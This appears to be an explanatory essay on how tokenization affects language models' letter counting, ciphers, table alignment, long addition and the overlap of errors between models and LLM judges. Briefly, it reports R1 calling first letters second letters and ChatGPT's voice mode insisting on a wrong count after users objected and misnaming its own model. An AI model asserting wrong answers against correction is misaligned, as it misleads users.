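Even the best models in *SubTokenTest* got fewer than half of the cipher items right. R1 scored 43%, GPT-5 40% and o4-mini 38% at high effort. The task uses Morse code and the Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of one, "Wetlands" becomes "Xfumboet".

These scores require every character to be correct. On a measure of similarity between the answer and the solution, V3 scored 0.56 and R1 scored 0.96, so reasoning brought most answers close to the solution. The passages are often a sentence or longer, and a model that gets 19 letters out of 20 right will rarely finish one without an error. A similarity of 0.96 may be good enough for decoding a message, but it would not be for a password.

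The results on the aligned tables are harder to explain. The model receives the cell contents and has to line up the columns by writing the exact number of spaces after each entry. R1 scored 23.9%, below V3's 41%, but GPT-5 scored 36%, above GPT-4's 21%.

Writing the letters out helps a model read its input, but it may help less here because part of the difficulty is in writing the final table, which still has to be in ordinary tokens. A model can calculate in its chain of thought that a cell needs seven spaces, but tokenizers often merge several spaces into one token, so producing exactly seven also requires the model to have learned how long each of those tokens is.

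V3's apparent lead over R1 may not be real, however. Most percentages in *SubTokenTest* are whole numbers, as they would be with 100 items per task, but a score of 23.9% is impossible with 100 tables. Hou and colleagues may have left out tables that they couldn't extract from the answers, in which case the models' scores are based on different tables. The small distilled model's results also suggest this, since it scored 57.1% on alignment, ahead of V3, R1 and GPT-5, but got only 21% of the cell contents right.

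### The second-letter test

A reasoning model can also fail because it never applies the method to the right letters. In January 2025, Kyle Orland of Ars Technica asked several models to write a short paragraph in which the second letters of the sentences spelled CODE. For example, the sentences could begin with "Scientists", "Coding", "Editors" and "Geometry". Language Log's *AI systems still can't count* (2025) reports the results and adds some trials.

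When asked for a paragraph in which the second letters spelled CODE, R1 and o1 both used the first letters instead, and R1 claimed that these were the second letters. The more expensive o1 pro succeeded after thinking for 4 minutes and 10 seconds. When the post's author gave o1 the same task, it "sort of got it right", except in how it counted characters that weren't letters. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro made the same mistake as R1.

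One commenter blamed the tokenizer. Another pointed out that people also find it much harder to think of words by their second letter than by their first. The tokenizer may have made it harder to find suitable words, but it doesn't easily explain why R1 called an initial C the second letter of its word, because R1 could have spelled the word out to check. Paragraphs with a message in their first letters are a common form of wordplay, and the models may have written that more familiar kind instead.

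Each system had only one or two attempts, too few to estimate failure rates. But o1 got different results on the same task, which suggests that a model that can check letters may not do so every time.

### Text with a noisy character after every letter

Some text requires a model to do the reverse of spelling out and join letters into words. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, looked for a way to stop students from pasting exam questions into chatbots. They inserted an invisible character after every visible one, so that "the" reached the model as six tokens, three of them noise.

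They tested models on grade-school maths problems with one, two or three noisy characters after each letter:

| Model | Clean text | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's reasoning model | 94.4% | 88.5% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking on | 95.6% | 57.5% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking off | 94.1% | 43.4% | 2.6% |

DeepSeek's model solved most problems even when three quarters of the characters were noise. Thinking raised Qwen3-30B's score by 14 points with one noisy character but made no difference with three noisy characters.

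Single-letter tokens caused little of the damage. When Zhuo and colleagues removed the noise and gave Qwen3-32B every character as a separate token, its accuracy fell only from 95.6% to 93.0%. Llama 3.1 70B fell from 93.6% to 88.3%, and the smallest Qwen3 model fell from 58.9% to 24.0%. At least for large models of 2025, this weakens Uzan and Pinter's objection that models can't cope with separated letters because such text is unfamiliar. But a model can understand a maths problem without reading every letter correctly, so the result doesn't fully transfer to counting.

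Some models rewrote the noisy problem as clean text before solving it. With one noisy character and thinking off, Qwen3-30B did this without being told to in about two thirds of its answers, while Llama 3.1 70B did it in only about 5%. Qwen3-30B was right in about half of the answers where it rewrote the problem and a third of the others. Problems that are easy to rewrite may also be easy to solve, but a direct test also gave evidence that rewriting helps. Telling Qwen3-30B to remove the noise raised its accuracy from 43.4% to 66.0%, and giving it one worked example raised it to 78.8%.

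The models wrote whole words, although Zhuo and colleagues had expected them to copy the letters and skip the noise. After t, h and e with noise between them, the next token was "the". The researchers conclude that a model works out the meaning first and then writes text that fits it. This works well for maths problems, where the sentence helps to identify each word. It would presumably work less well for a serial number, because no context can show that a letter is missing.

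### Letting a program count

A model with a code tool can avoid counting. It writes a short program such as `"strawberry".count("r")`, and a computer runs it and adds the result, 3, to the text the model continues from.

A model that writes code to examine a word doesn't need to remember how the word is spelled. It only has to copy the word into the program, and it can copy a token without knowing the letters inside. Software then converts the tokens back into characters, so the program receives the exact spelling. The word may need different tokens after an opening quotation mark than it did in the question, but models have had a lot of practice writing the same word with and without a space before it.

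The model can still miscopy the word. If a user asks about "strawberrry" with an extra r and the model writes the usual spelling into its program, it will get a correct count for the wrong word. The model also has to recognize that it should use the tool. A tool is less useful when a task mixes letters and meaning, as in the second-letter test. A program could check whether a paragraph spells CODE, but the model would still have to write the paragraph.

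Code works much better than spelling out on long texts. One of Larni and colleagues' tasks was to extract the passage between two character positions in a document of 200 to 500 words. A model that spells out the text might have to number more than a thousand characters, while a program can extract the passage in one line. Without a tool, no model got more than 6.75% right when given four worked examples, even with thinking on. Larni and colleagues recommend ordinary software for this task and for counting the single-letter edits that separate two words.

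A chatbot's correct answer on a test doesn't show whether the model itself can count if the chatbot can run code in the background. Zhang and colleagues switched off all tools "to prevent any potential cheating", though a user has no reason to see a correct program as cheating.

### Removed or worked around

Reasoning would have removed the cause of these errors if the model no longer had to spell words out to get them right. That could happen if the model received the letters in its input, or if it had learned the spelling of its tokens so well that its direct answers were as good as its reasoned ones.

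Reasoning has not changed the tokenizer. R1 uses the same one as V3, and o4-mini uses the same one at every effort setting. The drop at low effort is evidence that o4-mini also lacks reliable immediate access to the characters on a Gomoku board. If it had that access, it should not have lost 55 points on diagonals when it had less room to write. Reasoning therefore works around these errors rather than erasing them, because their cause stays in place.

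This argument has a gap, because less reasoning also leaves fewer steps for tasks that need them however the input is tokenized. GPT-4o mini counted poorly when it answered directly, even when each letter had its own token. Some of o4-mini's loss at low effort may therefore come from unfinished searches along the diagonals rather than from hidden characters. To separate the two causes, researchers could give o4-mini the same boards with each stone as a separate token. If its low-effort score rose close to 97%, the tokenizer would explain most of the loss.

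Larni and colleagues provide a further hint that tokens still matter during reasoning. With thinking on, accuracy at counting the characters in an English word was 100% for one-token words and 75% for words of six or more tokens. But as in their results for direct answers, the words with more tokens were also longer, so length may explain some or all of the drop.

One reply is that none of this matters to users. If a model reliably spells out a word whenever a question depends on its letters, users get the right answer, and only researchers need to care what the model could do without spelling. People who multiply large numbers on paper are also working around their limited memory, and nobody trusts their results less for it.

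Removing the tokenizer might not serve users better, either. Hou and colleagues note that experimental models without fixed tokens still struggle with character-level tasks. By contrast, spelling text out let R1 score 94% on typing logs that V3 always got wrong.

The reply is convincing for short words and reasoning models with enough room to write. But it holds only if the models are reliable, and o1's two attempts at the second-letter test show that it was not in early 2025. Reasoning also costs more. Counting the letters of one word takes perhaps a few dozen extra tokens, which is cheap, but a company that masks card numbers in thousands of customer records would pay for about 13 times as many tokens with R1 as with V3. If it chose V3 to save money, it would get the masking wrong in 46% of the texts.

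## Where tokenization still shows in models of 2025 and 2026

Reasoning models can work around the way tokens hide individual characters, but people still run into tokenizer errors in current products. The most informative measurements come from adding long numbers, because the digits of a wrong sum can show how the tokenizer grouped the digits in the question, while a wrong letter count gives little hint of its cause.

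### The same sum with and without commas

In 2024, Singh and Strouse tested how much digit grouping affects addition. They had the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 solve 90 additions of seven- to nine-digit numbers, each preceded by eight worked examples. Both models group digits in threes from the left, unless commas make the groups start from the right.

| Model | Without commas | With commas |
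|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.6% | 97.8% |
| GPT-4 | 84.4% | 98.9% |

The familiarity of commas in large numbers doesn't explain why they helped, because GPT-3.5 did about as well when Singh and Strouse used a space, a full stop, a dollar sign or a hash instead, as in 8#302#080. The extra computation that separators allow, by adding tokens before the model finishes its answer, doesn't explain the gain either, because separators that kept the groups starting from the left, as in 830,208,0, often made the results worse.

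Nearly all the difference came from sums with more digits than either of the numbers added. On a larger set of problems, GPT-3.5 got only 8.25% of these sums right when the numbers were written without commas. When the sum was as long as one of the two numbers, it did about as well without commas as with them. In the wrong answers, apart from a few unusable replies, the first three digits were always right and the fourth was always wrong. A wrong answer to 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536, for example, would start with 118 and then have a wrong digit instead of the 3. The number of carries had no visible effect, although more carries make a sum harder for people.

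The tokenizer caused these addition errors, because they occurred where grouping digits from the left misaligned the numbers with their sum, and this pattern disappeared when the groups started from the right. The evidence is weaker for letters, since Xu and Ma found no general improvement when they separated the letters of words.

GPT-3.5 could also regroup the digits itself. When worked examples led it to repeat the problem with commas before solving it, it did almost as well as when the question already had commas. Adding commas only to the answer helped much less. As with spelling out a word, the model had to write out the regrouped digits before it could use them.

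The effect was just as strong in later versions of GPT-3.5, weaker in GPT-4, and stronger again in GPT-4 Turbo. Singh and Strouse suggest that larger models are better at overcoming the grouping and that GPT-4 Turbo was smaller than GPT-4. OpenAI has not published either model's size, so their explanation is a guess.

### Random sums with up to 100 digits

Bie and colleagues at Google extended this work to models of 2025. They generated 100 pairs of random numbers at each length from 1 to 100 digits, for a total of 10,000 problems. The prompt asked for the sum and added, "Write just the answer." In grading, they ignored commas and accepted any reply that contained the exact sum.

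Every model became much less accurate as the numbers grew, except a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. Most models already got a noticeable share of problems wrong at 20 digits. The version with code also failed occasionally, because it either miscopied the result or didn't run a program.

Most of the errors were of two types. In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as if one of them had slipped sideways. The numbers 555555 and 123456, an example from the paper, show the effect:

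| Slip | Numbers added in effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 555555 + 123456 | 679011 |
| One digit | 5555550 + 123456 | 5679006 |
| Three digits | 555555000 + 123456 | 555678456 |

Bie and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if its first six digits matched a sum in which one number was shifted by up to ten digits relative to the other. A random answer would match one of these sums about twice in 100,000 tries, so chance can explain few of the matches.

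In a close carry error, the model makes the wrong decision about whether to carry when a column's sum is close to 10. In 11 + 19, the right-hand column adds up to 10, and a model that fails to carry writes 20 instead of 30. In 10 + 19, that column adds up to 9, and a model that carries anyway writes 39 instead of 29. Such an error usually leaves most of the answer correct, while a misalignment can change nearly every digit.

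| Model | Digits per token | Errors of either type | Most common slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Up to three | 87.9% | Three digits |
| GPT-4o | Up to three | 77.5% | Three digits |
| GPT-5 | Up to three | 62.9% | Not stated |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | One | 92.4% | One digit |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | One | 60.4% | One digit |
| Gemma 3 27B | One | 55.6% | One digit |

Misalignment caused most of GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, while Claude Opus 4.1 mostly made close carry errors. Some of the remaining errors were runaway answers, which were at least 50% longer than the correct sum and sometimes thousands of digits long.

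### Slips of one token

Claude and GPT-4o most often slip by three digits, and Gemini and Gemma by one, which matches the size of their tokens. A model that lines up two numbers token by token could produce this pattern by being off by one token. That mistake would be one digit for Gemini, which receives each digit separately, and three for GPT-4o, which receives 555555 as 555 and 555. The pattern would be hard to explain if tokens played no role.

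The sample is small, though. All three models with single-digit tokens come from Google, and Gemma 3 uses the same tokenizer as Gemini 2. Gemini and Gemma may therefore share other features that produce one-digit errors.

GPT-5 provides separate evidence, because it was more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three, especially with longer numbers. Its tokenizer splits a 12-digit number into four groups of three digits, but a 13-digit number into four such groups and a single digit. GPT-5 could therefore do better on a longer sum than on a slightly shorter one. Bie and colleagues then looked for regular cycles in the misalignment errors of all the models. They found a clear three-digit cycle for GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, and none for Gemini or Gemma.

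The explanation for GPT-3.5's errors does not by itself account for this cycle. GPT-3.5 failed when the sum had more digits than the numbers being added, but that happens in about 60% of random sums at any length above one digit, so it is no less common at multiples of three. Those lengths have a different advantage, because grouping the digits in threes gives the same result from the left as from the right. The number 123456 becomes 123 and 456 either way, while 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7 from the left but 1, 234 and 567 from the right. When the length is a multiple of three, GPT-5 therefore receives the same digit groups that it would receive if the number were written with commas.

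This would help most if GPT-5 also wrote its answers with commas, which the grading allowed. Researchers could test the idea by putting commas in all 10,000 questions. If the grouping causes the cycle, the advantage of multiples of three should disappear.

### Carrying errors and single-digit tokens

The close carry errors look more like random slips. Bie and colleagues compared them with a simple model in which each borderline carry goes wrong independently with the same probability p. The probability of getting all n borderline carries right is (1 − p)^n. About a fifth of columns produce a borderline carry, so a sum of two 75-digit numbers has around 15. If p were 2%, the language model would get all 15 right about 74% of the time.

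To check this, they selected problems with exactly 15 borderline carries and counted how many of those carries each model got right before its first carrying error. The counts followed the prediction closely for Gemma 3 27B and less closely for some other models, several of which were more reliable at the last borderline carry. On this account, which makes no reference to tokens, longer sums produce more carrying errors because they contain more chances to make one.

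Tokens may still influence where the carrying errors fall. After setting aside the sums without commas that gained a digit, Singh and Strouse had 81 errors left, 77 of them off by one. Nearly all of these 77 were in the last digit of a token in the answer, where the carry has to come from digits in the next token, which the model hasn't written yet. Bie and colleagues don't break their carrying errors down by position within a token, so the same may be true of GPT-5 and Claude.

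Bie and colleagues also found that the models with single-digit tokens tended to make more misalignment errors overall, so it is difficult to blame three-digit tokens for misalignment in general. They suggest that longer tokens may reduce these errors, with a short token at the end cancelling part of the benefit. A reduction is plausible because longer tokens leave the model fewer tokens to line up. A 99-digit number takes 33 three-digit tokens but 99 single-digit ones.

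So the tokenizer seems to determine how far a number slips, as in the three-digit slips, but a model that receives every digit separately can still misalign numbers. It is unknown whether Claude would misalign numbers less often with single digits, and the Gemini results suggest that it might not.

Comparing finished models can't isolate the effect of tokenization, because the models also differ in training. Singh and Strouse say the ideal experiment would train the same network on the same text with different rules for tokenizing digits, but that this would be too expensive for universities and hard to make fair. Three-digit tokens fit more numbers into the same token count, so if both models trained on equally many tokens, the one using three-digit tokens would be trained on more numbers.

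Bie and colleagues also don't state how much reasoning each model did. They describe the models as frontier reasoning models, and although the prompt told them to write just the answer, a reasoning model may still write a hidden chain of thought first. None of the several other prompts they tried gave significantly better accuracy, but the reasoning setting can make a large difference. Changing it moved some of o4-mini's scores on character-level tasks by more than 50 points. The results are good evidence about the kinds of errors these models make, but they don't show how often GPT-5 would fail at its highest reasoning setting.

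### "Strawberry" and "cranberry" in April 2026

Letter errors in public products are harder to diagnose, because the evidence is mostly screenshots. On 28 April 2026, the official ChatGPT account on X announced that ChatGPT could "at long last" count the r's in "strawberry". A user, Nathan Espinoza, replied with a screenshot in which it found only one r in "cranberry". TechRadar's *ChatGPT anunció que por fin puede superar la sencilla prueba* (2026) then tested both words with GPT-5.5. The model correctly counted three r's in "strawberry" but only two in "cranberry", which also has three. When questioned, ChatGPT called its answer a simple counting error.

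According to 24tv.ua's *ChatGPT наконец-то может ответить на вопрос*, the announcement didn't say which model it was about, although OpenAI had introduced GPT-5.5 five days earlier. Both news sites suspect that the company had built in answers to famous questions. A Language Log reader had already received the answer "two" for "cranberry" in December 2024, at least 16 months before OpenAI's announcement.

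These errors may occur because tokenization hides the letters in a word from the model. If ChatGPT has learned the letter count for "strawberry" from years of online discussion, it would still have to recall the spelling of "cranberry" and count. But both wrong answers were too low, as were most wrong answers when Fu and colleagues tested words with repeated letters in 2024. A model could undercount repeated letters even if it received each letter separately. Screenshots and a reporter's single trial can't show which cause produced the errors.

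OpenAI's post also presented as solved ChatGPT's habit of recommending walking to a car wash 50 metres away, which overlooks that the car has to get there too. TechRadar's reporter found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 still recommended walking. Answering this question doesn't depend on spelling or anything else that tokenization obscures, so a quick wrong answer to an easy question isn't in itself a sign of a tokenizer problem.

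### Two p's in "Google"

In May 2026, TechCrunch reported that AI Overviews, the generated answers at the top of Google's search page, counted two p's in "Google". PC Gamer's *'There are two 'P's in the word Google'* reported the same answer in the Chrome browser. The answer later disappeared from Chrome but still came up in Firefox. AI Overviews also counted one r in "enigmatic", then correctly spelled the word letter by letter, without an r.

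Shrivastava's *Google AI Overviews draws criticism after failing to spell basic words* repeats more of TechCrunch's examples. AI Overviews counted one r in "poop", spelled "journalism" as "journadism", and correctly counted one p in "Trump" but spelled the name "Trpum". Financial Express' *Why Google’s AI cannot spell ‘Google’* instead describes an answer that spelled "journalism" correctly but counted two d's in it. Both accounts may be accurate, since the answers could change between attempts.

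Probes can recover much of a token's spelling from a model's internal numbers, and AI Overviews itself spelled "enigmatic" correctly. The usual explanation of spelling errors is therefore too strong as a general claim. Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, gave that explanation to TechCrunch when he said that a model has one encoding for the word "the" but doesn't know about its T, H and E.

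The "enigmatic" answer suggests that the order of the steps contributed to the error. The count came before the spelling, so the spelling couldn't affect it. A chain of thought would normally put the spelling first. The wording of the question may also have contributed, because "How many Ps are in Google" suggests that there are some. Fu and colleagues found that models rarely reported letters that weren't in a word, but their question asked for a count of every letter, so it didn't suggest any particular one. Financial Express reports one case in which AI Overviews first found two t's in "Armaan" and then corrected this to none.

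"Trpum" is a better candidate for an error caused by tokenization. It has the right letters and the right number of them, but the p comes two places too early. This fits the evidence from CharBench that tokenization obscures the position of letters more than their number. But it is only one example, and an unusual one, because the name must be very common in training data.

Google responded that counting within words was "a known challenge for LLMs" and that it was working on a fix. PC Gamer's reporter suspected that the fix might be to switch off AI Overviews for such questions, since the answer about "Google" had vanished from one browser. That would stop users from seeing the wrong answers but would not improve the model's spelling or counting.

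### Three e's in "seventeen"

In a video posted on 13 September 2026, a content creator called Husk asked ChatGPT's voice mode how many e's are in "seventeen", and it answered three. Landymore (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* that it then spelled the word aloud correctly, with all four e's, but kept answering three through several rounds of objections. The tokenizer hiding letters can't explain this failure, the best known of that month, because ChatGPT spelled the word correctly and still gave the wrong count.

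By then, the model had produced each letter separately, so it had the spelling available when it repeated its count, even if the spelling had been hard to recall at first. It either miscounted the letters or failed to revise its earlier answer, or both. Some models of 2024 made the same kind of error with "strawberry", spelling the word correctly and then giving a total of two.

The voice models take in audio and produce speech directly, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI GPT-Live Brings Search Into ChatGPT Voice*, so the word may not have reached the model as ordinary text tokens. In that case, the usual explanation that the written word was split into pieces may not apply.

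### The best model and the model that answers

In the video, ChatGPT said it was running on GPT-6. An OpenAI employee replied to Husk that the voice mode was using an older model, GPT-Live-1, which could pass a question to a stronger model but hadn't done so. Landymore reports that Husk asked why it wouldn't do this when a user objects to an answer, and that the employee called that a good point.

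GPT-Live-1 was older than GPT-6, but OpenAI was still promoting it. Three days before the video, OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* offered the model to outside developers and advertised its ability to delegate deeper reasoning. OpenAI designed it to keep a conversation going while another model works in the background. A question about the letters in "seventeen" sounds too easy to delegate, which may be why GPT-Live-1 answered it directly.

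The answer a user gets from the voice mode also depends on a setting. Search Engine Journal reports that at launch, the Instant setting used GPT-5.5 Instant for its replies, while Medium and High used GPT-5.5 Thinking. Voice systems that all answer under the name ChatGPT can perform very differently. On GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, GPT-Live-1 scored 84.2% at the High level, compared with 45.3% for ChatGPT's previous voice mode, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT can now listen and talk at the same time*.

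Google didn't say which model wrote the AI Overviews answers or how much reasoning it used. A search engine has to answer enormous numbers of queries quickly, which is a strong reason to use a cheap model with little reasoning. The answer about "enigmatic" gave the count before the spelling, which also fits a direct answer. TechRadar's article doesn't mention a reasoning setting for GPT-5.5. Fast or direct answers are therefore the likely common factor in the three cases, but "seventeen" is the only case in which OpenAI's employee confirmed that a stronger model was available and wasn't used.

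None of these failures is good evidence about a company's strongest model. OpenAI's *Recent news* lists "GPT-6 and Intelligent UI for everyone" on 7 October 2026, after both ChatGPT failures. But users couldn't predict how well the voice mode works from a high score for GPT-6 with plenty of reasoning, either. Landymore objects that few users know about these hidden switches between models. In the video, the voice mode gave the wrong name for its own model, which supports his point.

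### Measurements that stop before late 2026

The published tests described so far are older than the models now in use. Bie and colleagues tested no models released after 2025, and the newest OpenAI model in Hou and colleagues' benchmark of practical character-level tasks is GPT-5. Ni tested newer models such as GPT-5.4, but on numbers, not letters. Larni and colleagues tested newer open-weight models, but none with more than 32 billion parameters.

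These studies therefore don't give an error rate for letter questions on GPT-6 or the other leading models of late 2026. They also don't compare the same model across a company's products. A useful test would put a few thousand letter questions to the text chatbot, the voice mode and the search page, at every reasoning level, and record which model answered each time. It would need to include ordinary words such as "cranberry" and "seventeen", because companies have had two years to fix errors on "strawberry". Until someone publishes such a test, the public evidence on these products is mostly screenshots and videos, and people are much more likely to post a ridiculous answer than a correct one.

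## Whether different tokenizers still make models fail on different questions

A user who doubts ChatGPT's count of the r's in "cranberry" can ask Gemini the same question. Because the two models use different tokenizers, they might miscount different words. Gemini's answer is a useful check on ChatGPT's if they do, but it adds little if both models miscount the same words.

### Co-failure rate and error agreement

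The co-failure rate is the share of questions one model gets wrong that a second model also gets wrong. Error agreement is the share of the questions both get wrong on which they give the same wrong answer. Suppose model A gets 100 questions wrong, model B also gets 70 of them wrong, and B gives the same wrong answer as A on 42 of those 70. The co-failure rate is 70%, and the error agreement is 42 out of 70, or 60%.

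A user who compares the two models' answers would see the following on A's 100 errors:

- On 30 questions B is right, and the disagreement exposes the error.
- On 28 questions B is wrong in a different way. The disagreement is a warning, but neither answer is correct.
- On 42 questions both models give the same wrong answer, and the user gets no warning.

The proportion of errors that go undetected is the product of the two rates, 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42. If the two models' errors were unrelated, the co-failure rate would equal B's overall error rate. For example, if B were wrong on 10% of all questions, it would be wrong on only about 10 of the 100 questions A got wrong.

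### The argument for lost variety

There is an argument that such checks become less useful as models improve:

1. Different companies use different tokenizers.
2. The errors that tokenizers cause therefore fall on different questions.
3. Larger models and reasoning models stop making these errors.
4. The remaining errors are the ones that models have in common, so a second model catches a smaller proportion of them.

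Different companies sometimes use the same tokenizer. For example, Meta's OPT models reused the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-2 (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025, *TokSuite*).

Different tokenizers treat most common English words alike. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *Where a Model Sends Its Own Repeated Token*, used 4,090 short strings, mostly the 2,000 most frequent words in a text collection, with and without a space before them. Of these strings, 3,355 (82%) are a single token in all 19 of the study's models, which fall into seven tokenizer groups. Vocabularies built for other scripts differ far more. Adding one model with a non-Latin vocabulary of 30,000 tokens cut an earlier set of shared single-token strings from 3,471 to 152. For English text, then, tokenizers differ mainly in how they split rarer words, numbers and symbols.

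### Whether letter errors fall on different words

Some evidence suggests that models make these errors in different places. Uzan and Pinter found almost no overlap between models' letter-counting errors in CharBench, although the models differed in training as well as in tokenizers. In long additions, GPT-4o and Claude tend to misalign the numbers by three digits and Gemini by one, so two models that both make this mistake will usually give different wrong sums. That lowers their error agreement, and a user who compares the sums will notice a problem.

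But tokenization can also make errors more alike. A model that can't retrieve a word's spelling may guess a likely answer, and which answer is likely depends on the training text, which different companies' models largely share. GPT-4o answered "two" for "strawberry", and so did the ordinary model that had just spelled the word out correctly. Two examples don't show how common this was, but Datta and colleagues found a similar pattern over thousands of questions. The Qwen and Gemma models they tested have different tokenizers, but both families nearly always answered "1". When the correct count is two or three, two such models would nearly always give the same wrong answer, so their co-failure rate and error agreement would both be close to 100%.

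Counting questions also have few plausible wrong answers. Fu and colleagues found that most wrong counts of repeated letters were too low. For a letter that occurs twice, the only lower counts are one and zero, and a model is unlikely to answer zero for a letter it recognizes in the word.

Tokenization can therefore cause errors without making models err in different ways. A second model is more useful as a check only when the errors are tokenizer-specific, meaning that where they occur or what form they take depends on the tokenizer.

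### What happens when letter errors disappear

An invented example shows when the disappearance of tokenizer errors would matter. Two models take the same test and make 100 errors each. Each model gets 20 of the test's 40 letter questions wrong. Of each model's remaining 80 errors, 56 are on questions that both models get wrong.

The second model misses half of all the letter questions, so if the two models' letter errors are independent, it misses about 10 of the 20 that the first model misses. If the same words are hard for both models, the overlap is larger, say 18 of the 20.

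| Case | Shared letter errors | Other shared errors | Co-failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter errors fall independently | 10 of 20 | 56 of 80 | 66% |
| Letter errors mostly coincide | 18 of 20 | 56 of 80 | 74% |
| Neither model makes letter errors | None | 56 of 80 | 70% |

Eliminating the letter errors raises the co-failure rate from 66% to 70% in one case and lowers it from 74% to 70% in the other. The rate would stay the same with 14 shared letter errors, because the models would then share letter errors exactly as often as other errors. Eliminating letter errors therefore reduces variety only if the models share them less often than their other errors, and having different tokenizers doesn't guarantee that.

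Even when the co-failure rate rises, the user is better off. In the independent case, shared errors fall from 66 to 56, and the rate rises only because the first model's total errors fall faster, from 100 to 80. But a user who remembers that the second model is right on 34% of the first model's errors may trust it too much, because it is now right on only 30%.

The example also gives letter questions a lot of weight. If only 2 of the 100 errors involved letters, one of them shared, and 70% of the other 98 were shared, the co-failure rate would be 69.6%, and eliminating the letter errors would raise it only to 70%. Tokenizer-specific letter errors could still matter a great deal to someone who checks serial numbers, even if they hardly matter to someone who asks about history.

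### Shared errors on general benchmarks

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models agree on wrong answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one run by Hugging Face and the other, Helm, by Stanford University. The expected rates of agreement assume that a model picks at random among the wrong options. Helm's questions have three wrong options each, and most of Hugging Face's have nine.

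| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Mean error agreement | 42.3% | 60% |
| Expected from random wrong answers | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Pairs of models above the expected rate | 100% | 97.5% |

Random guessing is a weak baseline because some wrong options are more tempting than others. A person who half-remembers a topic would also choose certain wrong answers more often than chance predicts. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, including those that are nearly right.

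More accurate models agreed more often on their errors. The regression for Helm implies an expected error agreement of about 74% for two models from different companies that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average, and about 52% for two that are each one standard deviation less accurate. On Hugging Face, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points to agreement, and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. Models of similar size also agreed more.

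The analyses did not include the tokenizer as a factor. The analysis of Hugging Face's models covered company, architecture, size, generation, accuracy and whether the model was a mixture of experts, which uses only part of the network for each token. The analysis of Helm covered only company and accuracy. Models with the same base architecture often have the same tokenizer, so a shared tokenizer could account for some of the 7.6 points, but so could shared training text.

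Models from different companies can make nearly identical errors. Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, so a user comparing their answers would have caught almost none of those errors. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also report that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Their measure builds on an older one that corrects for accuracy:

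similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

In the older measure, two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. Two unrelated models with 90% accuracy would both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so the expected agreement is 82%. If they agreed on 91%, they would be 9 points above the expected agreement, out of a possible 18, so their similarity would be 0.5. Goel and colleagues refine this by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the probability each model gives every option, not only its top choice.

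This trend resembles the last step of the argument for lost variety, but the loss of letter errors can hardly explain it. The leaderboard questions that Kim and colleagues used cover subjects such as law, economics and computer science. Few of them depend on the letters inside a word, so letter errors cannot have been a large share of the total. A likelier cause is that the models were trained on more similar text. Another possibility is that accurate models get the easy questions right and miss only those with the most tempting wrong answers.

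### When one model judges another

Developers often use one model to judge other models' answers, because people are too slow and expensive. Kim and colleagues simulated this by marking an answer correct whenever it matched the judge's own. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because shared wrong answers counted as correct. They underrated more accurate models, because a correct answer was marked wrong whenever the judge had got the question wrong.

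Goel and colleagues had nine models judge whether free-text answers to 8,707 questions were right or wrong, without access to the solutions. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B to be correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version of the test, for which the correct answers were known, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%.

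The preference extended to models outside the judge's own family. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose answers resembled their own, and the relationship held after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.65. Picking a judge from another company therefore does not necessarily avoid this bias. It is unknown whether a different tokenizer would help, because neither study varied the tokenizer on its own.

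### Studies of model similarity from September 2026

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a way to predict which pairs of models share errors. They collected about 50 answers from each of 38 models, including GPT-5.6, to each of 100 open-ended prompts. They compared two models' answers with a file compressor. If two texts compressed together take up little more space than one compressed alone, they have many patterns in common. They repeated the comparison on scrambled text to correct for how often each byte occurred.

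They then tested the same models on ten benchmarks unrelated to those prompts. On all ten, pairs of models whose writing differed more shared fewer wrong answers. The relationship was modest, with an average correlation of -0.216 after controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning.

Their measure of shared errors is how often two models gave the same wrong answer, out of all attempts in which at least one of them was wrong. They correct this rate for chance using how often the other 36 models gave each wrong answer to the same question, which is a stricter baseline than random guessing. The corrected score, which would be zero at chance, was 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar writing and 0.086 for those with the least similar.

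Even the most different pairs therefore shared more wrong answers than expected by chance. Some of this excess must come from questions hard for every model, because the correction assumes each model's errors are spread evenly over the questions. The compressor worked on bytes, not tokens, and the main analysis had no variable for the tokenizer. Different tokenizers might contribute to the differences in writing, but these results can't show whether they do.

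Vera Zúñiga compared the effect of the tokenizer with that of the model family by giving models the same token twice in a row and recording each model's most probable next token. For tokens that a model didn't repeat again, agreement between models on the next token was 20 percentage points higher if they were from the same family and 12 points higher if they had the same tokenizer.

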